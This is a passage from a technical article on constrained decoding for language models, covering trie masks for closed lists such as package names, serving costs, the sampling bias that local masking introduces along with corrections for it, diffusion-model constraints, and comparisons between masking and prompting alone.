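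The arrays take at most 12 bytes per node. With eight-token identifiers and a table for the first two levels, the upper limit is 72 megabytes per million items plus a fixed 17 megabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes for 20 million videos. Actual memory use was at most three quarters of that, because many video identifiers begin with the same tokens.

STATIC cannot be applied directly to package names. Each of its identifiers has one fixed spelling in tokens, which avoids the mismatch between characters and tokens, and its small token set makes the table of pairs practical. For a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, the same table would have 23 billion cells. A token trie of package names could use the three arrays without the table, but it would have the same restriction on splits as any token trie.

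With thousands of beams, the logits themselves take up a lot of memory. *Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention* (Jhaveri, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes two LinkedIn systems. One uses 2,000 beams to find candidates for recruiters, and the other uses 1,800 to find qualifications matching a member's profile. In both, each identifier has three tokens. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens and four bytes per logit, 1,800 beams would produce about 1.1 gigabytes of logits at every step, and the mask would discard nearly all of them.

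The Trie-Head output stage keeps only the logits of the tokens that can occur at the current position, either 256 or 8,192 of them. It must still compute the softmax denominator over the whole vocabulary, because beam search compares probabilities across beams, so it adds up the denominator in chunks and discards each chunk afterward. A second change lets all beams share one copy of the prompt's attention data.

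Together, the two changes raised throughput by a factor of up to 5.57 over a version that applied the trie in Python. The masks account for less than half of this gain. At one typical load on the qualification system, Trie-Head alone raised throughput by a factor of 1.21, the shared prompt data alone by 2.52, and both together by 4.23. On the recruiting system, each change alone gave a factor of 1.50, and both together gave 2.37. The single-change figures come from separate builds of the software, so they are only rough estimates of each change's contribution.

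Both versions produced only valid identifiers, but the results differed slightly. On average, 97.5% of the identifiers matched for the qualification system and 93.6% for the recruiting system. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can swap two beams with nearly equal scores.

### Lists that change while the server runs

Stored masks are valid only if the list stays the same while the model writes. When a registry gains new packages, a server can build a new automaton in the background, which takes a few seconds for PyPI, and then switch to it. A server can also handle a different tool list for each request, since each build takes 33 to 40 milliseconds for the trie or a few milliseconds for LLGuidance. STATIC builds its arrays in an offline job, and Su and colleagues leave updates in a running system to future work.

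Some lists of valid strings change as the model writes. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine under development for the food-delivery service Uber Eats. The model writes a page of results containing twenty stores with several menu items each, about 843 tokens in all. Every store must deliver to the user's address, every item must be on the menu of the store above it, and no store may appear twice. Each store the model writes shortens the list for the rest of the page, so a program can't prepare the masks beforehand.

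Their solution is to leave the trie unchanged and count. They number the entries in the order in which the trie lists them, so that the entries below any node form an unbroken range. For the four packages, the numbers are h5py 0, numpy 1, numpydoc 2 and scipy 3, and the node for "num" covers 1 and 2. Let E be the set of entries that this request may use and B the set of those already used. A token is allowed if its node's range contains more members of E than of B:

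$$|E \cap \text{range}| > |B \cap \text{range}|$$

Suppose a company has approved numpy, scipy and h5py, and the model has already written numpy in the current install command. The range of "num" contains one approved entry and one used entry, so the program blocks "num". A program that checked only at the end of a name would let the model write "num" and then leave it with no valid way to finish. Since the program keeps E and B as sorted lists of numbers, each count takes two binary searches. If a package turns out to be malicious, the same method could block it without rebuilding the automaton.

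The counting is cheap, but the coordination is not. Fang and colleagues ran a model with 0.6 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B200 GPU, where an unconstrained token took 2.1 milliseconds. A direct implementation, which walked the trie on the GPU, took about 10 milliseconds per token, or five times as long. The GPU's computing units were active at most 5.4% of the time. Every small operation on the GPU has a launch cost, and the CPU then has to wait for the result. If a batch contains G groups of outputs that need different masks, and each launch and wait costs k, a step costs roughly

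$$G \cdot k + \text{a small amount of arithmetic}$$

Of the 36 implementations tested, the fastest walked the trie on the CPU while the GPU ran the forward pass, then sent all the lists of allowed tokens to the GPU in a single transfer. It reduced the time per token by 65.9%, to about 1.7 times the unconstrained time. When requests arrived faster than the original version could finish them, it roughly doubled throughput, from 0.35 to 0.69 pages per second.

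This seems to contradict STATIC, which was designed to move the trie from the CPU to the accelerator, but in both studies the slow versions made one processor stop and wait for the other. STATIC looks up masks for 140 beams in one fixed operation, so it needs only one launch for all of them. At light load, the Uber Eats system has only a few outputs in progress, each with its own rules, and the CPU has time to handle them during the forward pass. Fang and colleagues expect the GPU to do better with many beams, but did not test this.

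A larger model does not necessarily make the time spent on the constraint negligible. On a model with 4 billion parameters, a partly optimized CPU version saved 4.0 milliseconds per token over the direct implementation, compared with 2.1 on the small model. The suspected reason is that a slower model leaves more requests in progress at once, so each step has more groups to handle.

Without the trie and its rules, the model produced well-formed pages 63% faster, but none of the stores on them existed. Fang and colleagues checked 2.4 million store identifiers generated with the constraint against the catalogue and found no violations. They had also tried to express the rules for a general grammar engine, but the exact version did not compile, and a simplified one accepted identifiers for items that do not exist.

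### Limits at the hosted providers

A developer who calls a model through a company's API cannot change the logits and has to use the company's own feature for structured output. These features limit how many permitted values a field can have. Xu and Bouyarmane, who consulted the providers' documentation in February and March 2026, give a limit of 1,000 values for OpenAI and about 120 for Google's Gemini. For Anthropic, they cite a limit of 180 seconds for compiling the constraint and infer from it a limit of a few hundred values. Companies revise these limits, so the current documentation may differ.

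Xu and Bouyarmane treat these numbers as evidence that general-purpose engines slow down too much on long lists, but in their own tests XGrammar compiled 10,000 names in about a quarter of a second in one case and 1.2 seconds in another, far below any of these time limits. If a few hundred values took 180 seconds, each would take around half a second. The providers may use different software or keep the limits low for other reasons, such as protecting servers that many customers share.

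A developer can divide a list that exceeds the limit into groups, have the model choose a group, and then have it choose an entry within that group. The longer of the two lists is shortest when the number of groups is about the square root of the number of entries. The 74,719 American diagnosis codes would need 274 groups of up to 274 codes, which fits OpenAI's reported limit but not Gemini's. The second call adds time. In Xu and Bouyarmane's single-request test, the two-stage method took 3.9 to 5.1 seconds, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 seconds for the trie on the whole list. If the model chooses the wrong group, it can no longer choose the right entry.

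## How masking changes the model's probabilities

An early choice can rule out the right entry in a single list, as it can in a two-stage list. A mask preserves the relative probabilities of the tokens it allows, but not those of the finished entries.

### Local masking and exact conditioning

Suppose a program samples from the unconstrained model again and again, throws away every output that is not on the list, and returns the first one that is. This procedure gives exact conditioning. If C is the closed list and p(w | x) is the probability that the unconstrained model writes entry w and then stops, then

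$$p_{\text{exact}}(w \mid x) = \frac{p(w \mid x)}{\sum_{w' \in C} p(w' \mid x)}$$

The formula divides every entry's probability by the same number, so an entry that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

Local masking rescales at every step instead. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the allowed mass at each step, meaning the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to the allowed tokens. An entry made of the tokens v₁ to vₙ then has the probability

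$$p_{\text{local}}(w \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(v_t \mid x, v_1 \dots v_{t-1})}{m_t} = \frac{p(w \mid x)}{m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n}$$

Here the divisor depends on the path. If the model mostly wanted to write something disallowed along the way, the divisor is small and the entry's share comes out too large. (Both formulas assume one way of splitting each entry into tokens. With several, the probabilities of the splits add up.)

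Suppose a company has approved only numpy and scipy, and a user wants to speed up a slow numerical loop. The model gives "num" a probability of 0.06 and "sci" 0.04, and the other 0.90 goes to tokens that begin neither name. After "num", "py" has a probability of only 0.1 because "ba" is more likely. Numba is a real package that speeds up numerical code, but it isn't on the list. After "sci", "py" has a probability of 0.9. For simplicity, assume the model always stops after "py".

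| | numpy | scipy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "py" next | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the whole entry | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| Allowed mass, both steps multiplied | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Share under local masking | 60% | 40% |
| Share under exact conditioning | 14% | 86% |

The unconstrained model is six times as likely to write scipy as numpy, but local masking makes numpy the more likely output. After "num", the mask allows only the token that leads to numpy, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1, and numpy gets the probability that the unconstrained model assigned to numba.

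Exact conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for the listed names, but those probabilities may not favor the most useful name. For example, numpy may be a better substitute than scipy for someone who wanted numba. Sampling until a listed name appears is also slow in this case. Only 4.2% of the unconstrained outputs are on the list, so the program would need about 24 attempts on average.

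### When the two differ

Alpay and Senturk write exact conditioning as a rule for single tokens. Let h(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model, having written x, goes on to finish a valid output. Then

$$p_{\text{exact}}(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x) \cdot \frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

In the example, h is 0.1 after "num", 0.9 after "sci" and 0.042 at the start, so "num" gets a probability of 0.06 × 0.1 / 0.042, or 14%. Local masking leaves out h. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two rules agree at a given step exactly when h is the same after every allowed token.

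They also bound the difference when h varies. If Γ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of h after an allowed token, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions is at most ln Γ. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. In the example Γ is 9, so the bound is 2.2, and the actual divergence is 0.56. A second bound, on the difference in the probabilities, is √(½ ln Γ). That difference can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when Γ is above about 7.4, as it is here.

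A simpler bound follows from the two formulas for whole entries. The divisors are all at most 1, so neither method gives an entry less than its unconstrained probability. If 95% of the model's unconstrained answers to a request are on the list, the two methods agree on at least 95% of the probability, and no entry's share can differ by more than 5 percentage points. The distortion is small when the model would rarely leave the list without the mask. It can be large when the model gives high probability to a name that isn't on the list, which is also when the mask is most needed.

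Even a model with no preferences produces biased output under a mask. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) use a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and a list of three strings, 001, 010 and 100. Exact conditioning gives each string a probability of one third. A mask gives 100 a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, because the model starts with 1 half the time and 100 is the only string on the list that starts with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a list of 17 strings, of which only 00000 starts with 0. Under a mask, 00000 appears half the time instead of one time in 17. Names in a package registry are just as unevenly spread, since thousands start with some tokens and only a single obscure package starts with others.

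### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding makes the example worse. It picks "num" (0.06) over "sci" (0.04), and the mask then forces "py", so it returns numpy every time. Unconstrained greedy decoding also looks only one token ahead, but it could continue "num" with "ba". The mask removes the continuation that made "num" likely, and greedy decoding can't go back and choose "sci".

Beam search can repair this, because it compares its partial outputs again after each token. With two beams, it keeps both "num" and "sci" after the first step. What happens next depends on which scores the program uses:

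- With the model's original probabilities, numpy scores 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 and scipy scores 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, so scipy wins.
- With the rescaled probabilities, "py" has a probability of 1 in both beams, so numpy scores 0.6 and scipy 0.4. Numpy wins, and extra beams would not change that.

The program therefore has to apply softmax to the whole vocabulary and then drop the disallowed tokens without rescaling the probabilities of the rest, as LinkedIn's Trie-Head does.

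A narrow beam can still lose the best entry. If the list also contained h5py and the model gave "h5" a probability of 0.05, a search with two beams would keep "num" and "h5" and drop "sci". Each extra beam adds computation at every step.

### Scoring a short list exactly

When the list is short, a program can skip the mask and compute the exact formula. It runs every entry through the model, multiplies the original probabilities of the entry's tokens and of the end token, and divides each product by the total of the products to get the entry's score. It can then return the entry with the highest score or draw one at random in proportion to the scores. The total is the probability the model originally gave to the whole list. The program can treat a low total, such as the 4.2% in the example, as a warning that the model gave most of its probability to strings outside the list.

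The model reads the prompt only once, and entries with the same beginning can share work through a token trie. The model then processes one token for each node below the root. For Xu and Bouyarmane's list of 100 made-up tool names, exact scoring would take 455 tokens, compared with a handful in a single name, but the GPU can process the nodes at each depth together. Their list of 10,000 names would take about 36,500 tokens for every answer. PyPI would require more than 700,000 tokens for each package name generated, since every entry ends at its own node.

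A program that needs only the most probable entry can often avoid most of this work. A partial output's probability never rises as tokens are added, so the program can extend the most probable partial output first and stop when no remaining partial output is more probable than the best finished entry. In the example, it extends "num" and finds numpy with probability 0.006, then extends "sci" and finds scipy with probability 0.036. It can then ignore every branch whose first token has a probability below 0.036. Unlike beam search, this method always finds the most probable entry, though in the worst case it still has to visit much of the trie.

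### Reweighting several samples

Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the bias during generation. The program generates several outputs in parallel, called particles, and gives each one a weight. At each step, it picks a token for every particle and multiplies the particle's weight by the ratio of the model's original probability for that token to the probability with which the program picked it. With ordinary masks, this ratio is the allowed mass, the factor that local masking divided out. Occasionally, the program redraws the particles in proportion to their weights, copying heavy ones and dropping light ones.

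In the numpy example, a particle that writes numpy ends with a weight of 0.01 and one that writes scipy ends with 0.09. If the program picks one finished particle in proportion to these weights, the share of numpy moves towards the exact value as the number of particles grows:

| Particles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of numpy | 60% | 41% | 26% | 16% | 14% |

A single particle gets no correction because there is no other weight to compare its own with. Running many particles takes a lot of compute, so Dang and colleagues try to choose better tokens in the first place. Their first stage is a mask that takes the token limit into account, as Asadulaev's rule does. The second stage also estimates how likely a valid ending is, which amounts to estimating h.

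This estimate comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. It is so much simpler than a language model that a program can add up the probabilities of all its valid continuations exactly. The hidden Markov model was fitted to two million sequences sampled from the language model, which took a few GPU hours in total, and then combined with the automaton. For each candidate token, the program mixes the language model's probability with the hidden Markov model's probability of that token given that the output ends up valid.

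The main test had 1,000 requests for which Llama 3.1 8B had to write the correct function call in JSON. Dang and colleagues give these accuracies for masks alone and for the version with the largest hidden Markov model, both with reweighting:

| Particles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks | 66.4% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Masks with estimated endings | 66.5% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 71.5% | 71.6% |

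Reweighting alone added 3.3 points, and the estimate added about two more. Some of those two points probably come from the token limit rather than the probabilities, because with 16 particles ordinary masks still left 4.6% of the outputs invalid, while the new masks left none. On 500 database questions, accuracy with eight particles was 67.2% for ordinary masks and 69.1% with the estimate, a difference of about ten questions. With a single particle, the estimate lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%.

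The hidden Markov model's estimate is slow to compute. With it, each token took between 3.1 and 10.2 times as long as without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. With ordinary masks, each token took 1.08 times as long, and with the mask that takes the token limit into account, 1.10 times.

### A correction learned from the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues' system, SHIM, also estimates h, but from information that a grammar engine already has: the parser's state, which records the completed symbols; the lexer's state, which records progress within an unfinished symbol; and the candidate token. To train it, they sample 1,000 outputs per grammar from the unconstrained model, record these three features at every step, and label each step by whether the whole output was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network learns to predict that label. During decoding,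 SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each allowed token. Disallowed tokens stay at minus infinity, so the correction cannot make an output invalid.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The logistic regression came closer to exact conditioning than ordinary masks on 12 of them, and the average KL divergence fell from 0.165 to 0.038. The 113-fold reduction that the paper highlights comes from a single grammar. Outputs also took slightly less time on average (2.52 seconds against 2.97), which they attribute to the correction steering the model away from choices that force long completions. On four database queries, the divergence was lower for three and higher for the fourth (0.375 against 0.251). Divergence measures how closely the output follows the model's own probabilities, so these results don't establish whether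 more of the formulas or queries were correct.

### Which corrections help on a closed list

The bias also occurs with closed lists, as both toy examples with zeros and ones show. But the gains were measured on function calls, formulas and database queries, and only some of those gains should carry over to a list of names.

With a closed list, the gain from finishing within the token limit disappears, because generation always finishes if the limit is long enough for the longest entry. Reweighting works unchanged. It needs only the allowed mass, which a program can add up from the model's probabilities before rescaling them, and the automaton can be any size. When the list is too long for exact scoring, reweighting is the most practical of the corrections, though it requires running several particles for the few tokens of a name.

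The hidden Markov model is harder to transfer. According to Dang and colleagues' complexity formula, part of the work at each step grows with the square of the number of transitions in the automaton. Xu and Bouyarmane's trie for 100,000 names has about 907,000 nodes and almost as many transitions, so the square is about 800 billion, before multiplying by the number of hidden states. A version designed for tries could avoid most of this work, since each node has only one incoming transition, but the published version is for general automata.

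SHIM has a different problem, which is that none of its three features describes the user's request. On a closed list, the lexer's state is the position in the trie. After "num", "py" may have a probability of 0.1 for a user with a slow loop and 0.95 for one who wants to multiply matrices. A correction trained on both requests would learn an intermediate value and apply it to both. This mattered less in the SQL test, where each grammar was specific to one question. A list of 50 intent labels would give SHIM enough training data, but exact scoring takes little compute for a list that short and needs no training.

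### Models that fill many positions at once

The methods so far rely on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them over several steps. At each step, the model predicts separate probabilities for every blank. A program draws a token for each one, keeps some of them, usually those the model is most confident about, and turns the rest back into blanks. (The literature calls the blanks masks, but they have nothing to do with the masks that remove disallowed tokens.)

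Masking by prefix fails for diffusion language models because there is often no complete prefix, as the second position may need a token while the first is still blank. Tokens that each appear in some valid string can also be invalid together. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but combining the first character of ".1" with the second character of "1." gives "..", which is not. Similarly, if the valid strings are the package names numpy, numpydoc, scipy and h5py, choosing tokens separately can produce "sci" followed by "pydoc", but scipydoc is not on the list.

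Some methods draw the tokens independently, check whether the result can still become valid, and draw again if it can't. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that conflicts become frequent when the model fills many positions at once, so these methods may run out of attempts. If each of five names in a reply had a 54% chance of being valid, all five would be valid in about 5% of draws.

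Dang and Ermon use the automaton to draw all positions jointly. Let pᵢ(v) be the model's probability for token v at position i, out of n positions. The program first works backwards and computes, for every state q, the total probability β of reaching an accepting state from there:

$$\beta_n(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_{i-1}(q) = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, \beta_i(\delta^*(q, v))$$

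The program then moves forward from the start state, picking each token with a probability proportional to pᵢ(v) times the β of the state that the token leads to. β has the same role as h in the exact rule for left-to-right models. Finding h requires running a left-to-right model again for every possible continuation. A diffusion model has already predicted every position, and within a step it treats the blanks as independent, so the program can compute β by adding and multiplying numbers it already has. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) computes the same kind of total for a list containing only "cat" and "cut", using one matrix of transition probabilities per position.

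Suppose the model has to fill two blanks with one of the four packages. At the first it gives "sci" 0.5, "num" 0.4 and "h5" 0.1. At the second it gives "pydoc" 0.6, "py" 0.3 and other tokens 0.1. Taking the most probable token at each position produces scipydoc, which is not on the list. Working backwards, the program computes β as 0.9 after "num", since both "py" and "pydoc" are allowed there, and 0.3 after "sci" and "h5". Multiplying each first token's probability by its β gives 0.36 for "num", 0.15 for "sci" and 0.03 for "h5", which add up to 0.54. The program therefore picks "num" 67% of the time, and the final shares are 44% for numpydoc, 28% for scipy, 22% for numpy and 6% for h5py. Drawing the two tokens independently and keeping only the valid strings would give exactly the same shares.

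In Dang and Ermon's tests, the method helped most where unconstrained models often broke the format. On one set of function calls in JSON, the diffusion model Dream-7B produced valid output only 31% of the time with random sampling, and the constraint raised its accuracy from 22% to 69%. With greedy decoding, 87% of its outputs were already valid, and accuracy rose from 64% to 72%. On math problems with greedy decoding, accuracy barely changed.

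The basic version more than doubled the time per answer, from 24 to 52 seconds, because it handles one position after another. A faster version first draws the automaton's state in the middle of the text, then repeats this for both halves in parallel, which cut the added time to 4%. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of states, which is manageable for the roughly 1,000 states of the function-calling automata but not for a long list. A list of names doesn't need the faster version because each name has only a few tokens. If the position where the name starts is known, each node of a token trie can occur at only one position, so the backward pass uses each transition once. For Xu and Bouyarmane's 10,000 names, that is about 36,500 transitions, which takes very little computation compared with running the model.

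Closed lists also avoid a problem with JSON. Cao and colleagues prove that a DFA can need at least 2ᵏ states to accept an object with k required fields in any order. Earlier exact methods kept the automaton small by fixing the order, which forbids many valid outputs. When DConstrain allowed every order, the model DiffusionGemma's accuracy on function calls rose from 37% to 82%.

Sampling exactly at each step does not guarantee exact sampling overall. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three positions and two tokens, a and b, where a valid string is any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last position already contains b, and the program fills the middle one next. The model initially gives a and b equal probability in both empty positions. If the middle is a, the first must also be a, which has a probability of 0.5. If the middle is b, the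 first can be either token. The program therefore picks a for the middle with a probability of 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. But once the middle is a, the model raises the probability of an a in the first position to 0.9, so the program should have picked a with a probability of 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%.

Their correction, TWISTER, also uses particles. It multiplies each particle's weight by the new estimate of the chance of a valid result divided by the old one, here 0.9 / 0.5, which restores the right proportions. Both estimates come from backward passes the sampler already runs, but each particle needs its own runs of the model. Filling all the blanks in a single step also removes the bias. This is feasible for a name of two or three tokens, but the model then chooses each token without seeing the others, so its probabilities for the whole name are likely to be worse.

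## Masking compared with prompting alone

A developer who wants a name from a list can also put the list in the prompt and tell the model to answer with one of its entries. This needs no automaton and works with any model whose context has room for the list. To measure what the mask adds, a test has to run the model on the same prompt with and without the mask.

### The same prompt with and without the mask

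Xu and Bouyarmane ran this test on six models, which had to label short texts from four public datasets. TREC has 42 types of question, MASSIVE has 59 intents for user requests, Banking77 has 77 intents for messages to a bank, and CLINC150 has 150 intents for requests from ten domains. The prompt listed all the labels and asked for one of them and nothing else. Without the mask, a fuzzy string comparison matched each answer to the labels, so small differences in spelling did not count as errors.

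The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of the models, first without the mask and then with it.

| Model | TREC | MASSIVE | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3 → 23.7 | 53.4 → 53.8 | 4.8 → 24.8 | 8.8 → 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 37.6 | 65.7 → 69.5 | 48.4 → 53.4 | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.3 → 41.6 | 74.6 → 74.6 | 48.8 → 56.8 | 72.4 → 63.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 63.6 → 63.7 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 71.6 → 71.6 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
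| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 → 72.9 | 76.8 → 79.3 | 78.2 → 81.3 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

The mask raised accuracy in 14 of these 20 pairs, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four. The standard deviation across five runs was between 1 and 7 points, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

Masking helped most with models that did not follow the instruction. Without the mask, Qwen3-1.7B gave a recognizable label in 6.6% of its answers on Banking77 and 10.4% on CLINC150. Gemma3 12B gave one at least 99.5% of the time on all four sets, so there was almost nothing for the mask to fix.

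Xu and Bouyarmane report that a masked method was the most accurate in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. That count includes runs in which the model reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B on CLINC150 is one of the 21 because reasoning plus the mask reached 73.8% accuracy, although adding the mask to the single-pass prompt lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

### How a mask can lower accuracy

With greedy decoding, masking does not change an answer that is already on the list. Each token of that answer had the highest score at its step and is in the allowed set, so it still has the highest score after masking.

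This makes Gemma3's results on CLINC150 puzzling. Without the mask, 99.6% of its answers counted as valid, yet the mask lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. When the model reasoned first, those figures were 100% and 5.2 points. Many of the valid answers therefore can't have matched a list entry exactly. The fuzzy comparison probably corrected them, or the mask blocked a harmless difference such as a leading space.

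Suppose a bank's labels include card_payment_failed and failed_transfer, and the model would write "failed card payment" without a mask. A fuzzy comparison can match this to card_payment_failed. A mask allows "failed", because failed_transfer begins with it, and then allows only that label, so local masking commits the model early to the wrong one.

The test therefore compared a mask with a prompt followed by string matching, a serious alternative for a short list of distinct labels. String matching is riskier for package names, because the listed name closest to an invented one may belong to an unrelated package.

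Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The proof rests on the fact that local masking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer. The right answer's probability rises whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen along the way. Three conditions must hold:

- The prompt, and any reasoning before the answer, are the same with and without the mask.
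- The constraint allows the right answer.
- The scoring counts an answer as right only if it has the form that the constraint enforces.

The losses on CLINC150 do not contradict the proof, because fuzzy matching violates its last condition. The proof is about the right answer's probability under random sampling, but the argument about exact entries gives the same result for greedy decoding. The proof does not show that the right answer becomes the most likely one, because masking also raises the probabilities of wrong entries, sometimes by more.

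### Long lists

It is unclear how well prompting works on longer lists, or at what length it stops working, because Xu and Bouyarmane's figures conflict. One of their tables gives prompting 100% validity for every list from 10 to 10,000 tool names. Another gives 97%, 84%, 89% and 98% for lists of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 names, with no downward trend. Yet they advise practitioners that validity approaches 0% from 1,000 entries upwards. The tests may have differed in whether the prompt included the list and in how strictly the answer had to match, but the paper does not reconcile the figures.

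A mask keeps the output valid at any length, but the output can still be wrong. When Xu and Bouyarmane applied their method to all 74,719 American diagnosis codes, it produced only real codes but never the right one. On a list of 1,500 made-up product names, accuracy was 4%, compared with 0% for unconstrained answers matched to the closest name.

They attribute the result on the codes to the model rather than the mask. The entries average about seven characters, so the list must have contained codes without descriptions. The model had to remember which code belongs to which diagnosis, and a mask doesn't add that knowledge.

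### The dispute over whether constraints harm answers

A year before Nguyen and colleagues' proof, Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constraints often made answers worse. They tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a constraint that forced the answer into a JSON object. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B answered 81.1% correctly without the constraint and 73.7% with it. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding certain punctuation, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B fell from 84.1% to 52.6%. Some models without instruction tuning improved, such as the base version of Llama 3, which rose from 42.5% to 59.6% on SQuAD.

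Schall and de Melo's explanation is that the constraint blocks the model's most probable wording, often an introductory phrase, and leaves less probable tokens. They tested this on questions that a model answered correctly only without the constraint, and found that the first token of the answer had a lower probability with the constraint. Because they looked only at questions where the constraint did harm, their analysis doesn't show how often a lower probability leads to a wrong answer.

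Their main tests also changed more than the mask. They chose the best prompt separately for each model, task and decoding method, and only the constrained models had to write JSON. When they combined the constraint with a prompt written for ordinary text, the base version of Mistral 7B fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. A developer who uses a mask should therefore also describe the permitted output in the prompt.

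Accuracy was mostly less sensitive to the constraint when models chose among fixed answers, a task closer to picking from a closed list. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B scored 61.1% without the constraint and 59.9% with it. However, Phi-3 fell from 67.4% to 55.4% and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 from 54.4% to 41.0%. Schall and de Melo only simulated the constraint here, by placing the opening of a JSON object before the answer and comparing the probabilities of the options. No mask removed any option, so the drops come from the unfamiliar format.

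Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and required format fixed while testing eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before answering, a mask that enforced only the JSON format left its accuracy at 53.6%. A mask that also required exactly four letters raised accuracy to 71.0%, for example by restoring a letter that the model had found in its reasoning but omitted from its answer. A closed list is a constraint of this second kind, because it restricts the answer itself.

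In another test, four models classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting their output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. When the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", while the prompt still asked for the original words, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. A mask works best when it allows words the model would choose anyway.

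Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Many models wrap a JSON answer in the backticks of a code block. Nguyen and colleagues count such an answer as a failure, which favors the mask, though they acknowledge that this may seem harsh. Under this rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on a set of school math problems when it had to write JSON without a mask, and 86.7% with one. Stripping the backticks before scoring might close much of this gap. Xu and Bouyarmane use fuzzy matching, which favors the unconstrained model.

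*The Format Tax*, as cited in Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), reports that asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by about 1.6 more. Together with Nguyen and colleagues' results, this suggests that most of the harm comes from asking for an awkward format. This matters less for a one-word label or a package name than for a long JSON object.

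Masks reliably fix structural errors. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced the required structure in 78.6% to 92.9% of outputs without a mask, and in all outputs with one. Masks fixed missing fields and numbers written as text, but the models still misunderstood some instructions.

### Invented library features

A constraint can also harm accuracy when it excludes correct answers. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, studied code that uses nonexistent functions or parameters of real libraries. They generated a grammar from the libraries' built-in documentation and used it to constrain three small open models on three sets of Python tasks.

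The table shows the share of answers that failed with an error that invented features typically cause, and the share that passed the tests, without and with the constraint.

| Tasks | Model | Invented features (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma 2 2B | 10.4 → 12.6 | 5.9 → 6.3 |
| | Granite 3B | 10.4 → 6.7 | 8.9 → 6.5 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 6.7 → 6.6 | 34.2 → 29.9 |
| Odex | Gemma 2 2B | 5.4 → 4.8 | 23.5 → 20.8 |
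| | Granite 3B | 8.9 → 8.2 | 18.0 → 18.6 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 6.0 → 4.4 | 33.2 → 28.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma 2 2B | 22.2 → 18.1 | 10.0 → 11.5 |
| | Granite 3B | 18.4 → 21.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 7.6 → 8.2 | 40.9 → 38.5 |

Errors from invented features fell in six of the nine pairs, but the pass rate also fell in six. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models, passed fewer tests on every set. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give incomplete documentation as one reason, because the grammar then forbids calls that would have worked. This breaks the condition that the constraint must allow the right answer. The grammar also misses some invented features, because it checks a call only if the code uses the library's name or usual abbreviation. It does not check functions that the program imports directly.

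In one example, the task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart that marks each value with a line and a dot. Without the constraint, the model used a parameter that does not exist. With the constraint, it used only real parameters, but the program was still wrong.

A mask built from a full package registry does not have this gap, but one built from a company's list of approved packages does.

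### Reasoning before a constrained answer

In the other half of Xu and Bouyarmane's experiment, the model first wrote up to 300 tokens of free reasoning. It then received a second prompt containing this reasoning and generated a label, and the mask applied only to that label.

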